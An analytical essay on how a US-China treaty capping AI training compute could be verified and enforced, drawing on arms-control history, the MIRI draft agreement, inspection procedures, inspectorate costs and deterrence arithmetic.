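(s + d × (1 − s)) × reward ≥ s × gain − cost

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. The reward is the most the other side can offer for compliance, and a cheater loses it once its effort is discovered. The gain is how much better success would be than being punished, and the cost is what the attempt requires. If s is 10%, the cost is negligible and success is worth five times the reward, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If success is worth nine times the reward, monitoring has to catch at least 89%.

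Opening more sites to inspectors raises d, but it also gives the watching state more information it could use in a war. Beyond some point, that state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to honour the deal, so the host will not allow that much access. If the watching state needs more access than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible. This problem does not arise if satellites and spies provide enough information on their own.

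Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

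Their other cases are consistent with this. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to verify any limits on armies and aircraft. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have revealed that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and France would then have stopped relying on British protection.

The INF Treaty fits the theory but also exposes a difficulty with it. The sensor at the factory gate made inspection less risky, but Soviet leaders also decided that they had overestimated the risk, because their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. If the risk depends so much on who is judging it, the theory explains past failures better than it predicts which deal a government will accept. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the stakes in these cases were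 high, though other disputes also contributed to the failures.

A War on the Rocks article applies the argument to AI. One cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector checking its training runs could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The article calls for monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the host verify what the equipment has collected. The INF sensor did roughly this for missiles. For AI, the separation may not last, because a rival can store harmless-looking records of chip use and analyse them years later with better systems.

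### Are AI chips more like battleships or fermenters?

Partial verification worked best when the restricted objects were large and easy to recognise, when violations took years, and when a small breach brought only a small advantage.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. But building the battleship was itself a violation, whereas a data centre is only a place where one could happen. Negotiators dealt with a similar problem in SALT I by limiting silos, which they could count, instead of warheads. The MIRI draft does the same for chips by banning undeclared clusters. The comparison fails for small clusters that could still break the draft's cap, because they are no easier to recognise from outside than a fermenter.

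Speed is a bigger difference, because a battleship took three or four years to build, while 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. A challenge inspection on the chemical weapons model could come too late, since the host may keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The same chips could perform nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. They would need almost four months to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, so such an inspection could still interrupt the run. Buying and installing the chips is the slow part of the violation, but a government that already has them can skip it.

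Whether a small breach matters is the hardest of the three to judge. Britain could tolerate a Japanese battleship that was slightly too heavy. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because gaining a few weapons changes the balance of power far more for a state with none than for a state with a hundred. A compute cap resembles the limit of zero if one forbidden model could give its owner a lasting advantage.

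Scher and colleagues fear that a model trained in violation of the treaty could take over AI research and, within months or a few years, produce systems far more capable than people. Other governments might then discover the violation and have no useful response. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, such an enormous gain from cheating would require nearly perfect monitoring, and therefore the most intrusive inspections. War on the Rocks adds that a state expecting such a lead has little reason to accept monitoring. The temptation to cheat would be much weaker if leaders believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that the model would probably escape its owner's control, but the treaty would still have to restrain a leader who disagreed.

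There are also reasons to doubt that one violation would be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. The Soviet biological weapons programme grossly violated a total ban but did not win the Cold War for the Soviet Union. A training run just above 10^24 FLOP would not be decisive today, since developers have already released many models trained with more.

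The danger of missing a breach therefore depends on how far the cap sits below the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP and a decisive model needed 10^26, verifiers could tolerate missing a small breach, as the Admiralty could, provided that they caught anything approaching the higher figure. To reach that figure, a cheater would need a hundred times as many hidden chips as to reach the cap, or a hundred times as long. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so nobody can say how wide the margin is. The margin would also shrink as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, a hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years.

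## Who would inspect, with what rights, and would states accept it?

Whoever hires a treaty's inspectors has a large say in where they go and who reads their reports. For a compute cap, the inspectors could be an international agency, teams that the United States and China send to each other, or a small technical body that serves both governments.

### Three ways to run an inspectorate

The IAEA and the OPCW are the usual models for an international agency. In each, the agency's head recruits inspectors from many countries, a host government can reject individual inspectors in advance, and member states mostly see conclusions rather than raw data. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would create a similar agency. The United States and China would have to rely on officials neither controls.

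The INF Treaty and New START did not set up an international inspection agency. Each government chose its own inspectors, who reported directly to it, and no council voted on where they went. This arrangement suits two rivals who trust only their own experts, but it would be uneven for AI. Far more AI compute is in the United States than in China, so Chinese inspectors would have roughly seven times as much to check as American inspectors. Mutual inspection would also miss a forbidden training run in a third country.

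Scher and colleagues propose a Coalition Technical Body that would receive declarations, set inspection methods and keep lists of approved inspectors. The American and Chinese governments would run their own verification programmes alongside it, and the body would have to give both governments everything it learns.

| | International agency | Mutual inspection | Technical body in the MIRI draft |
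|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses inspectors | The agency's head; the host can refuse individuals | Each government; the host can refuse individuals | Accuser and accused together for challenge inspections; the US and China each send their own to approve training runs |
| Who sees the data | Agency staff | The inspecting government | The US and Chinese governments, in full |
| Who can block action | A majority of the council, or a host that shuts its gates | A host that shuts its gates | The US or China, by veto, or a host that shuts its gates |

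The MIRI design would place heavy demands on countries other than the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a language model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector inside its data centre. France's chip register would go to both governments, and France would have no equivalent right to see theirs. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, so France's obligations could change without its consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council can add members and that a small one decides faster. They also expect countries to join because only parties to the agreement could own or make AI chips.

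Either of the two Council members could also stop the technical body from working. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years and adopts its budget, and both decisions need consensus, so either government could leave the post empty or block the budget. Only Council members fund the body, and if the two governments split the bill equally, a default by one would remove half the money. American arrears have already hurt the OPCW.

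### Could an accused government block an inspection?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Any party can request such an inspection under Article X, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Nothing in Article X, in Article III on the Council's powers or in Article XI on disputes requires a member to abstain when it is the one under suspicion. Either country could also use its vote to block an inspection of a friendly country.

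The accused government has further chances to obstruct after that. Inspectors need its approval, and although the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people, the draft does not stop a government from withdrawing names at the last minute. If the inspectors find hidden chips, the Council decides under Article XI whether there was a violation.

An accuser whose request for a challenge inspection fails still has its own intelligence and the technical body's data. Under Article XI, the accused must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Article XII lets a party with credible evidence act alone as a last resort, including by sabotage and military strikes, and the Council reviews such an attack only afterwards. The draft therefore lets a government bomb a suspected data centre without the Council's approval but does not let it send inspectors there. The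 drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this, since they call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement.

They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| If the council cannot agree | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop it | Both of the two members to start it |
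| Does the accused vote? | No, and neither does the accuser | Yes, if it sits on the Council |
| Who picks the team | The Director-General, from a list the host cannot change once notified | Accuser and accused must both approve |
| Time to gain access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country |

A two-member council cannot copy the chemical weapons rule, which bars the accuser and the accused from voting, because nobody would be left to vote. The easiest fix is to let each member demand inspections on the other's territory without a vote, up to the yearly limit already in the draft. The INF Treaty used quotas like this, though only for declared sites. For inspections in other countries, the Council could keep its vote but let either member start an inspection.

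Twenty inspections a year may also be too few. Suppose satellite images and power records point to 76 suspicious buildings in one country, one of which holds the hidden cluster. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 26% chance of reaching it in the first year and would need nearly four years to visit them all. Good intelligence would improve those odds. A higher quota would too, but the host would suspect the other side of using the extra visits to look for secrets.

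The 24-hour deadline is much better than the chemical weapons one if the Council decides quickly, but the draft sets no time limit for its decision. An accuser that first asked for an explanation under Article XI could wait five days for it, and then another day for access. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could perform 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the cap, and the owner could load the chips onto lorries. The accuser would do better to go straight to Article X. Once the Council has called an inspection, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. They would probably be too late to stop a short training run, but finding the chips would be enough to prove a violation.

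### What may the host hide?

No government will open a military command centre to inspectors unless it can hide whatever the treaty doesn't cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules on managed access let the host cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

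These rules would work fairly well at an undeclared site, where inspectors only need to know whether there are more than 16 H100-equivalents. They can count chips with every screen switched off. Suppose a military complex has 200 rooms of about 200 square metres each, and inspectors may choose 40 to enter. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would fill about ten rooms, and the inspectors would have a 90% chance of entering at least one. If the cluster fitted into one room, the chance would be 20%.

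Inspectors at a declared site want to know what the chips are computing, and a host can hide this by logging off the computers. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows sensitive sites to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. Unequal treatment would also give a cheating government an obvious place for a forbidden training run. A stricter rule would require military sites to either accept sealed monitoring equipment or switch off their AI chips. That would close that loophole, but it could lead a state to refuse to sign the treaty.

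War on the Rocks doubts that managed access can resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy, because inspectors need more data to be more certain of compliance, and that data reveals secrets. If the host restricts the data to protect itself, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools make the problem harder because they find both violations and secrets in the same records. Even summary reports from chips could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is.

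As a remedy, the article proposes filterability, meaning monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else. In its example, national law requires companies to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat receives only a narrow set of these records, compares them with chip inventories, and requests managed access when the two do not match. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether such filtering would work against a determined state.

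As written, the MIRI draft fails this test. Article X forbids the technical body to filter or withhold any information from the American and Chinese governments, but it also requires challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The two rules are compatible only if inspectors filter the information on site, before any of it reaches the technical body, and the draft should specify this.

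Filtering would not protect the locations of the data centres, because the register has to contain them. Scher and colleagues say that concentrating chips makes them easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement, so each side would be giving the other a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this under START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their long-range weapons. But missiles in silos and submarines were built to survive or deter an attack, and a commercial data centre has no such protection.

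### What a bare cap would still need

A one-sentence ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would need at least eight further instruments before anyone could inspect anything.

| Instrument | What it has to settle | What the MIRI draft offers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which chips and operations count | Most of them; "AI chip" is unfinished |
| Declaration format | A common form, with units, serial numbers and rules on who may read it | A list of contents |
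| Inspection protocol | Notice, areas, permitted tests, reports | An outline for challenge inspections only |
| Managed access | What a host may hide and what it must show instead | One paragraph on sensitive sites |
| Trusted equipment | Who builds, tests and stores it | A task for the technical body |
| Revision of thresholds | Who can change the cap, and what happens if they disagree | Emergency changes for 30 days, then consensus |
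| Taiwan | How inspectors enter its factories | A suggestion in the commentary |
| Funding and staff | Who pays, how much and for how many people | Council members pay; no amounts |

Neither side will trust equipment that the other has built in private. A common answer in arms control is to make more devices than needed and let the suspicious side take some apart. If the host supplies 20 devices and has tampered with three, an inspector who dismantles ten at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one of the three. The inspector still has to recognise the tampering, so the devices should be simple.

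The procedure for changing the cap has the wrong default. As algorithms improve, the cap has to fall to have the same effect, but under the MIRI draft a permanent cut needs the consent of both Council members. The draft could instead schedule reductions that take effect unless both members agree to cancel them. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after a year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two.

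Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, while China claims it as a province and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make a similar declaration and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

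The comparison is encouraging, but China would have more power over the proposed Council than it has over the IAEA. Taiwan would be opening TSMC's factories to a body whose decisions China could veto and whose data China would receive in full. The draft also bars sales to outsiders by default, including chip-making machines. If Taiwan did not count as part of a party, TSMC could lose access to the Dutch machines it depends on, so the treaty would need an explicit exception. Taiwan might more easily accept an inspectorate with staff from neutral countries.

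### How large would the inspectorate be?

The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on whether they live at the sites or visit them. The IAEA provides a rough guide to fieldwork and cost per inspector. Its roughly 280 inspectors spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, or 50 days each. Its safeguards budget is around €150 million, or about €540,000 per inspector, including laboratories, analysts and equipment.

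Nobody has published a count of the sites that a cap would cover. The estimates below are based on an assumed 1,000 large sites, which is within Pilz and Heim's 2023 range for all data centres above 10 MW, and another 2,000 smaller sites left after governments have merged most of the small clusters. A visit takes two inspectors three days. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people.

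| Arrangement | Inspectors | Yearly cost at IAEA rates |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites visited four times a year, smaller ones once | 720 | €390 million |
| Two resident inspectors at each large site, smaller ones visited four times a year | 2,960 | €1.6 billion |
| Two inspectors on duty at all hours at each large site, smaller ones visited four times a year | 10,960 | €5.9 billion |

The second arrangement follows the example of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, as Scher and colleagues mention, stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Inspecting factories and carrying out challenge inspections would require about 350 more people, assuming that 30 factories each need ten inspectors and that ten-person teams make 20 week-long challenge visits a year in each of the United States and China. If both governments insisted on having their own staff at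 every site, the totals would roughly double.

Even the second arrangement would need more than ten times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. Recruiting them would be harder than paying for them. At $30,000 for each H100-equivalent, the world's stock would cost about $600 billion, so €1.6 billion a year is well under 1% of the hardware's value. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total, and inspectors who approve training code would need similar skills. A cap would put some of those researchers out of work, and the inspectorate could hire them. Western governments did something similar in the 1990s when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

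Inspectors would also need more equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If a rack holds 100 H100-equivalents, the world's stock of AI chips fills about 200,000 racks, and putting one seal on each would take nearly nine times as many seals as the IAEA uses.

### What the two governments have accepted so far

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to admit inspectors to its data centres. In September 2026 they agreed only to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI" dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but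 did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

In November, Bessent said the dialogue would have the governments exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. The reported aims do not include limits on training or access to data centres. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue at the Shenzhen meeting that month, but warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

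The clearest result from Shenzhen was the understanding on human involvement in military operations, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear from news coverage whether the dialogue held its own round by the November deadline. On the Shenzhen trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An international agency that inspected American data centres would seem to fit that description, so mutual inspection may be easier to present to this administration.

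China has shown more interest in new institutions. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, as a forum for cooperation and common rules, not as an inspectorate. Its support for this body is weak evidence that it would let foreigners inspect its clusters.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he argues cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also expects disputes over access, verification and security to threaten the talks.

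Experts outside government have gone further. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how researchers from both countries think AI commitments could become claims that each side can check. They sort the methods into those that rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials. The paper shows that Chinese and Western specialists can discuss verification in detail, but they do not speak for their governments.

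### What to build first

Appendix C of the agreement by Scher and colleagues divides their route into six stages. In the first, the two leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification. In the second, their officials open secure channels and begin the confidential exchanges on data centres and large training runs, which exclude model weights and algorithms. The third stage covers negotiations and trials of chip-use verification, and the fourth is the agreement itself. The last two cover the safe development of superintelligence.

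The order below puts the cheap and slow-developing measures early and the most intrusive ones last. Governments are not following it closely. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, although most of the first has yet to happen. That need not matter, because several measures can start separately.

1. **Domestic reporting laws.** Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, says that even the incident channel requires each government to make its own companies report serious incidents first. The same laws could make companies report their chips, with no foreigner involved.
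2. **Records at the factories.** Appendix C leaves full production monitoring until the fourth stage, which seems too late. Chip sales are growing quickly, and every chip that enters a register when it is made is one that nobody has to look for later. This step requires the Taiwan arrangement.
3. **Shared tests of equipment.** Engineers from both countries could attack prototypes on older chips at a neutral site, where no one's secrets are at risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for controls inside chips that could resist a capable state. They think fitting controls to existing chips could take one to two years if someone is already tracking them.
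4. **Site lists and trial visits.** The governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres in confidence and invite each other to a few commercial ones. These visits would train inspectors and show which managed-access rules work.
5. **Advance notice of large runs.** War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which each side must declare and allow monitoring of training above a set size, but may still carry it out. A joint secretariat could learn its job this way while a mistake would cost less than under a ban.
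6. **The cap and inspections on demand.** The ban should take effect together with a right to challenge inspections that the accused cannot veto, after both governments have rehearsed one.

The first four steps could fit inside the existing dialogue if it had permanent staff. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, introduced in phases. It also proposes adapting existing military channels, including the defence telephone link, to handle incidents involving military AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. Parallel work could produce the domestic laws and perhaps the chip registers, but trial visits would require each government to let the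 other's inspectors in.

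## How much detection is enough to deter a violation?

A treaty can work without catching every cheater. A government thinking of breaking a compute cap will weigh what it could win against what it could lose, and it has good reason to comply if:

chance of detection in time × loss imposed > chance of success × gain

Detection is "in time" if other governments learn of the forbidden run early enough to deprive the cheater of its benefit. The loss is the harm they then impose on the cheater, including the treaty benefits it forfeits, discounted by the chance that they do nothing. The project succeeds if it escapes timely detection and produces the model its owner hoped for. The gain is how much more that model is worth to the government than complying. Coe and Vaynman's inequality describes the same choice in more detail.

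The two chances are linked, because a project that others stop in time does not succeed. If d is the chance of timely detection and t is the chance that an undetected run produces the hoped-for model, the chance of success is (1 − d) × t. The condition then becomes:

d > (t × gain) / (loss + t × gain)

| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed if the run is sure to work | Detection needed if it has a 25% chance of working |
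|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 20% |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 71% |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 96% |

### A decisive prize and a dangerous one

People who expect superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance worry about the case in the bottom row. No method of finding hidden chips comes near the 96% chance of detection it requires, and doubts about whether the run will work barely lower that requirement. The same doubts lower it much more when the gain from cheating is smaller. If gain and loss are equal, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a cheater who expects only one run in four to work, compared with 50% for a cheater who is sure of success.

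A leader has less reason to cheat if the AI they would build might destroy them. Suppose a leader values a controllable superintelligence at 10 and losing control of it at -100. Cheating then has a negative expected value if the leader thinks the chance of losing control is above about 9%, even if nobody is watching. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. A leader who believed those experts would need little deterrence, but a treaty also has to deter leaders who think the risk is 1%.

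Fear can also lead a government to cheat. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that if Beijing held back its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. Washington would have the same incentive if it suspected Beijing. Even leaders who think superintelligence is dangerous may start a secret project because they expect a rival to build it anyway, and less carefully. Verification therefore has to deter cheating and also reassure each government that its rivals are complying, but the formula accounts only for deterrence.

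### Why detection has to come early

In the earlier illustration, other governments have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project. Their chance of discovering it within n months is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 46% over a year but only about 19% over a four-month training run.

If an undetected run is sure to work, a 46% chance of detection deters cheating when the loss from being caught is at least 1.2 times the gain from succeeding. At a 19% chance, the loss has to be 4.4 times the gain. To have a 50% chance of detecting a four-month run before it ends, the searchers would need a 16% chance of finding it each month, about three times the monthly chance that gives 19% over four months.

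These figures assume that the other governments can stop the run on the day they discover it. If they need two months to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, only a discovery in the first two months comes early enough, and their chance of stopping the run falls to 10%. Faster detection helps little if governments then take three months to decide what to do.

Searchers may still have time to catch a violation after training ends. If a finished model needed another year of work before it gave its owner a decisive advantage, they would have sixteen months in total and a 56% chance of finding the project. But the later they find it, the harder it is to undo, because its owner may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Whether there would be such an extra year is one of the main disagreements about AI.

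### Which caps could outsiders check?

Satellites may miss a site of up to roughly 10,000 H100s even when nobody is hiding it. At the 50% utilisation assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table compares this site with different caps, again assuming a 5% monthly chance of discovery and a run that is sure to work.

| Cap | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in a year | Time for 10,000 H100s | Chance of discovery before then | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
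|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 28 hours | 0.2% | 500 |
| 10^25 | 320 | 12 days | 2% | 50 |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 117 days | 18% | 4.6 |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | 3.2 years | 86% | 0.2 |

Outside detection alone cannot verify a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because an undetected site could exceed either within two weeks. Scher and colleagues propose the lower cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the higher one to Al Ramiah and colleagues.

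A cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest anyone has proposed, looks much easier to check from outside than lower caps, but it is still only partly checkable and will become less so as chips improve. Aguirre proposes this cap, and so does *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, which sets it a thousand times higher than the treaty Miotti drafted in 2023. One site of 10,000 H100s could not reach 10^27 in a year, but four could if they pooled their work without much loss. A deliberately hidden site could be ten times as large, and would then need only 117 days. With the chips that Epoch AI expects Google to be running in 2028, a 10 MW site could reach 10^27 in about 17 months.

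Raising the cap until verifiers can detect violations would reduce cheating and accusations, but it could also allow the dangerous models the cap is meant to prevent. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs about fifteen times the estimated size of GPT-5's. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side. If somebody trained a dangerous model legally, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive checks than those the high cap was meant to avoid.

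A high cap also makes cheating easier to hide, because developers would be allowed to own and run enormous training clusters, with all the staff and software that go with them. A company that had lawfully reached 9 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap by letting the run continue for another twelve days.

A better approach is to keep the legal limit low and judge verification by a separate number, the largest run that could escape notice. If that number is 3 × 10^26 FLOP and dangerous models need 10^28, the treaty works even though someone could exceed the cap three hundredfold. Better algorithms would shrink this margin. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, a hidden run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP two years from now would match a run of nearly 3 × 10^27 today.

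This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Under their proposal, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort, but concede that a small one might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. This makes the research ban harder to verify than the hardware limits, even though the ban would be needed to keep those limits useful.

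### What would the other parties do?

So far the loss has been an assumed number. In practice it depends on which penalties are available and whether governments would use them.

**Consultation** comes first in most treaties and carries no penalty for the accused. It is still useful, because an unregistered cluster may belong to a university that neglected to register it. In the MIRI agreement, an accused government has five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope this is short enough that the accuser will wait before doing anything drastic. But a cheater who is asked to explain learns that somebody has noticed, and could finish a short training run before the answer is due.

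Sanctions can impose large losses, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose a sanction would inflict a loss three times what a cheater hopes to gain, and the chance of timely detection is 46%. That chance is more than enough to deter cheating if detection is certain to bring the sanction. If the chance of the sanction being imposed is only one in three, the expected loss falls to 0.46 times the hoped-for gain. This is less than the 0.54 the cheater can expect to gain by escaping timely detection, so the treaty would not deter it.

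Recent relations between Washington and Beijing suggest that such doubts are realistic. In 2025 the Trump administration held back new sanctions and export controls over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Earlier that year China had retaliated against American tariffs so effectively that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that China can restrict rare earths and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

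Bessent spent months pressing for tighter rules on Chinese access to American chips before the administration issued even a modest one in November 2026, according to L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A breach of a treaty on superintelligence would presumably alarm leaders more than espionage or smuggling does. But a government planning to cheat might reasonably conclude from this record that it would have several months before others responded.

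**Trade restrictions** deter best when there is normal trade to lose, so a deal that lifted existing restrictions would give each side a reason to comply. A country that reduced its dependence on the other during negotiations would have less to lose, and NDTV reports that Xi is investing heavily in self-sufficiency at every level of AI technology.

Pressure can also be used to obtain a treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The United States would give up throttling in exchange for pacing, a deliberate slowdown of AI development. The threat is meant to produce an agreement and does not automatically punish a breach of one.

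**Disabling chips** acts directly on the violation. The MIRI agreement lets its council order a violator to give up AI hardware, and Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the agreement's text. The United States and China could install switches that permanently shut off each other's declared clusters, or keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would work well against a government that misuses its declared chips, but they wouldn't affect a hidden site full of older hardware. Each government would also worry that the other might use the switches in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

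Sabotage and force are the last resort under Article XII of the same agreement. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its targets, its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules, and because written conditions may limit abuse.

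The precedents cited for using force are the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are not reassuring about a conflict between great powers. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would honour a promise not to retaliate if the other bombed a data centre on its territory. An attacker would also need to know which building to hit, so force does not make up for poor detection.

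*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a similar deterrent would operate without a treaty. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres if necessary. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is appealing because states already have the means and motive for such sabotage. Critics doubt that a government could recognise a dangerous project in time, agree with its rivals on what counts as one, or be sure that an attack would do more than delay it.

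The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A country could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so its threat did not depend on discovering the attacker's plans in advance. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so it depends on early detection, just as a treaty does.

**Matching the violation** means the other parties resume their own training. This threat is the most believable, because a government that discovers a rival's secret project will want to resume training anyway. The response can also be fast. If other governments discovered a hidden site of 10,000 H100s halfway through a run to 10^26 FLOP, the cheater would still need 58 days to finish. A rival with 100,000 declared H100s, and with its data, code and staff ready, could complete a run of that size in 12 days. A cheater who expected this could hope for a lead of only weeks, or none, and would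 therefore have less to gain from cheating.

Matching a violation by training a second model works best when the cheater's model matters only because the other side lacks one. It is a poor remedy for anyone who supports a cap because superintelligence might escape human control, since the second model would be built more hurriedly than the first and the treaty would be over.

### Withdrawal, breakout and states outside the treaty

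A government can also break the rules openly. It could expel the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s and start training the same day. Detection would be certain, but the training run would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in twelve days. Arms-control negotiators call this interval the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that others would have time to act. A compute cap that leaves large clusters intact gives other countries far less time.

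Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan. They say that if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. In this case, verification does little more than give prompt warning of a violation, so the plan depends almost entirely on enforcement.

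Limits on computing speed would lengthen the breakout time without requiring any hardware to be scrapped. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the plans with a cap of 10^27 FLOP include such limits, 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's. If these limits refer to peak speed, the first allows a machine of about 5,000 H100s, which would need more than six years to reach the cap at 50% utilisation. The second allows about 50,000, which would need under eight months. To go faster, a government would first have to connect several machines, and inspectors could notice the new cables. Speed limits would help less under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which even the slower machine could reach in a little over two days.

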